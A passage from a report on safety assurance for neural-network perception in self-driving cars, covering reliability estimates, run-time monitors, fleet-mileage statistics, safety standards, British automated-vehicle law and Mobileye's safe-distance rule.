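Dong and colleagues assume that their data follow the operational profile. If the test data also follow it, the test error is a fair estimate of λ, and the method's estimates, which are a quarter or a tenth of the test error, need an explanation. They attribute the gap to the robustness of the networks, but the voting in step 3 could also cause it. If a network is wrong throughout a cell that has no recorded examples, its own votes give the cell the wrong label and the method counts no errors there. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that voting is a strong assumption where a network has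 such "failure regions".

The stated uncertainty also looks too small. For the main example, the published 97.5% upper bound on λ is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. The paper's formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which should give a bound of about 0.88% with the published variance of 0.000004. The published bound fits only if the column labelled as variance holds standard deviations, or if the calculation left out the square root.

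Several other assumptions are doubtful for a car:

- Each cell is supposed to have a single true label. For the underwater robot, the cells have a radius of 0.06, or about 15 colour steps. At night, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the road behind her by less than that, so the cell around her picture would also contain a picture of the empty road. Cell sizes also depend on the closest pair of differently labelled examples found so far, and collecting more data can only bring that distance down.
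- The recorded data are supposed to represent future use. Dong and colleagues note that developers often collect balanced training data instead, with similar numbers of each class. They suggest reweighting the data, or updating the profile while the system runs. Neither helps with a hazard that nobody has recorded or thought to simulate.
- Inputs are supposed to be equally likely everywhere within a cell, which is as unrealistic for weather and lighting as it was for the patches on traffic signs.
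- Errors in the estimates for different cells are supposed to be independent. If a shared fault, such as a biased profile, pushes them all the same way, the real uncertainty for 100 equally likely and equally uncertain cells is ten times the calculated one.

Huang (2022), in *Towards Certification of Deep Learning*, summarises the idea as reliability equals generalisation times local robustness. An experiment with a small wheeled robot shows why both need measuring. Dong and colleagues trained the robot's detector to recognise five traffic signs, then trained another version to resist attacks. The second version was more robust, but its average precision was about 0.81, compared with 0.98 for the first, and its overall reliability may have been lower too. The same kind of training improved the estimated reliability on the digits, the colour photographs and the underwater images.

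Bensalem, Cheng, Huang, Zhao and colleagues go further in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) and argue that existing verification cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical systems with learned components need. They doubt that any network for a real application can be free of failures, so they propose to guarantee a network together with a run-time monitor. The monitor groups earlier inputs by similarity and draws a box around each group. It accepts a new input that falls in a box of correct decisions and rejects one in a box of wrong decisions.

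As in the DeepDECS example, 300 new frames in one "good" box with no mistakes would put the error rate there below 1% with 95% confidence. The frames have to be new because the monitor's box was built around decisions already known to be correct. Bensalem and colleagues leave it to future work to combine the guarantees for single boxes with the probability that a new input falls in any of them.

### Evidence from miles driven

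Driving tests the whole vehicle, including the parts that a perception certificate leaves out. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation (2016) calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that it is as safe as human drivers. US drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate would drive n miles without a death with probability e^(−nR), where R is the rate per mile. This probability falls to 5% when n is about 3/R, or 275 million miles. A fleet that drives that far without a death has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human one. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

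At 30 mph, the human rate of one death per 92 million miles is one death in about 3.1 million hours. At 36 wrong frames an hour, the camera would produce about 110 million wrong frames in that time. To match human drivers, no more than one wrong frame in 110 million could lead to a death, even if nothing else in the car ever failed.

Fleet results so far are encouraging but come mainly from one company. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation, cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo covering 56.7 million driverless miles in the United States up to January 2025. Waymo reports 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. A separate study of insurance claims, using data Waymo provided, found 88% fewer claims for property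 damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

These results cannot show whether the vehicles have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers. A fleet as dangerous as the average US driver would have a 54% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death. Serious injuries are more common, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. If a type of crash is 20 times as common as a fatal one, about 14 million miles without one give the same confidence as 20 times that distance without a fatal crash.

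Waymo can now collect miles much faster. In Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026), the company's policy head for Europe says it provides more than 500,000 rides a week. If the average ride were five miles, passengers would cover 275 million miles in about two years. But Waymo would change its software many times in that period, and miles driven with one version are only indirect evidence about the next.

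Certificates have the advantage that engineers can recompute them for each new version of the network before anyone drives with it, though each certificate applies only to one exact set of weights. PREMAP2 averaged 204 seconds for a patch on a traffic sign with the harder network. At that rate, 10,000 cases would take one computer about 24 days, or 24 computers about one day.

Evidence about components can also reduce the miles needed, if it justifies some confidence in advance. Suppose a fleet either matches the human fatality rate or is twice as dangerous. An assessor who starts with even odds needs about 270 million miles without a death to be 95% sure of the better rate, while one who starts 90% sure needs about 69 million. Dong and colleagues intend their reliability estimates to provide this kind of prior knowledge. But if the assessor's 90% rests on wrong assumptions, the fleet skips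 about 200 million miles of driving that might have exposed the mistake.

### Do the standards require proof?

Four documents are especially relevant to learned perception in vehicles, and none of them requires a formal proof.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, for example when a camera works as designed but its detector fails to recognise someone. Under the standard, developers identify the conditions that trigger such failures, test the known hazardous scenarios, and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable. A certificate could be part of the evidence of how a detector handles a known condition such as noise, but it cannot help find unknown scenarios, because the perturbation set has to be chosen first.

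ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies safety engineering to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, verify and validate it, monitor it in use, and present an argument that it meets the requirements.

UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around the safety case for an autonomous product. Its principal author was Koopman, whose analysis of the San Francisco crash appears earlier in this report. The standard lists many topics that the case must address, including perception and machine learning, and requires independent assessment. Developers choose the methods and supply the evidence.

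AMLAS, developed at the University of York by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), is the most detailed about learned components. Two of its developers, Paterson and Calinescu, also led the work on *DeepCert* and DeepDECS described earlier. AMLAS has six stages: define the scope, write safety requirements for the component, manage the data, train the model, verify it, and integrate it into the system. Each stage produces evidence for part of the safety argument. A haze certificate would fit in the verification stage, where developers may use testing, formal verification or both. It would show that the detector meets one robustness requirement, but other evidence would have to show that this is the right requirement.

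This freedom is probably sensible, since developers could not meet a requirement for proof for a full-sized detector. But it gives them little guidance on how much a certificate adds to a safety case. Bensalem and colleagues complain that current standards offer only high-level principles and leave the concrete methods open to interpretation.

### The law in Great Britain

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a process to authorise self-driving vehicles. According to Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test", meaning it can drive safely and legally with nobody controlling it or watching the road in order to intervene. The Act also requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles to guide the Secretary of State for Transport in applying the test.

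The Department for Transport published the draft Statement on 17 June 2026. It sets the minimum standard at the safety level of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than that of average drivers, who may be tired, distracted or drunk. Waymo's comparisons with the general driving population therefore do not by themselves show that a vehicle meets that standard.

Ten principles in the draft describe how a vehicle should behave. For example, it should detect and respond to hazards, adapt to road and weather conditions, take particular care around vulnerable road users, and operate only within its design limits. The principles apply to the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and the draft does not require proofs about the vehicle's neural networks. Certificates would be supporting evidence, mainly for hazard detection.

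The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results soon and crash rates are known only after vehicles have been on the road. Kalra and Paddock's calculations support this reasoning. But without a target, developers have no official accident rate from which to derive the limits that the fault tree requires for each component.

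A United Nations regulation on automated driving, still in draft in June 2026, would require a structured safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. It would also require a safety management system and an evaluation of the manufacturer's test methods. The department expected the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if adopted.

By late 2026, the British system was only partly in place:

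- On 23 April, the government laid regulations for permits for automated passenger services, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). Applications for pilot services opened in May.
- On 7 July, it laid regulations that reserve terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for authorised or listed vehicles, as the Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) explains.
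- The Statement was still a draft in October. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, from an industry association that supports the draft, notes that the department had yet to analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final version.
- techUK expected the consultation on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) anticipated wider deployment from 2027.

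### What operators publish

Companies publish outlines of their safety arguments more often than the complete cases. Aurora, a US developer of driverless lorries, released its Safety Case Framework in 2021. Its top claim is that the vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, supported by claims that they are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), Waymo aims to show the absence of unreasonable risk and divides hazards into those of the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and its operation in service. Neither argument depends on a formal proof about a perception network.

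Oxa, which Newman and Posner founded in 2014 as Oxbotica, is the company closest to the Oxford research. Its public material emphasises simulation and computer-generated test scenarios. It appears not to have published a full safety case or a formal proof about its perception networks, although it may use methods that it does not publicise.

The best-known formal proof from the industry concerns driving decisions. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye define rules such as a minimum distance to the car in front. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s. The rear car keeps its speed for half a second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10 metres before braking and 50 metres while braking, and the front car stops in 25 metres, so the minimum gap is 35 metres.

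The rule prevents a collision only if the car measures the gap correctly, and Mobileye's argument that it will is statistical and relies on redundant sensors. A certificate could prove that the measurement is accurate enough under some conditions. If a verifier proved that the measured distance is never wrong by more than 2 metres in a stated set of conditions, the planner could keep a measured gap of 37 metres, and the proof that the rule prevents a collision would hold throughout that set. This requires a bound on a detector's position error, which *COMMIT* provided for some simulated scenes. A proof that a class label is stable would not be enough.

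Newer driving systems may have no separate distance measurement to certify, because one large network handles most of the driving task. The University of York's *Safe autonomous driving moves a step closer thanks to new ARIA funding* (2025) announces a £460,000 grant for SAFER-ADS, a York project that addresses such systems. The grant comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to show that developers can give AI quantitative safety guarantees.

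Simon Burton leads the project, and its team includes Calinescu. They plan to use simulated driving to study what happens when safety assurance has to extend from narrow components, such as object classifiers, to frontier AI models with a much broader role. They will also build a safety case compatible with current automotive standards and regulation. The announcement gives no results and does not specify how much of the case will rest on formal proof, although Calinescu's related project, ULTIMATE, develops methods to model and verify systems whose behaviour is uncertain.
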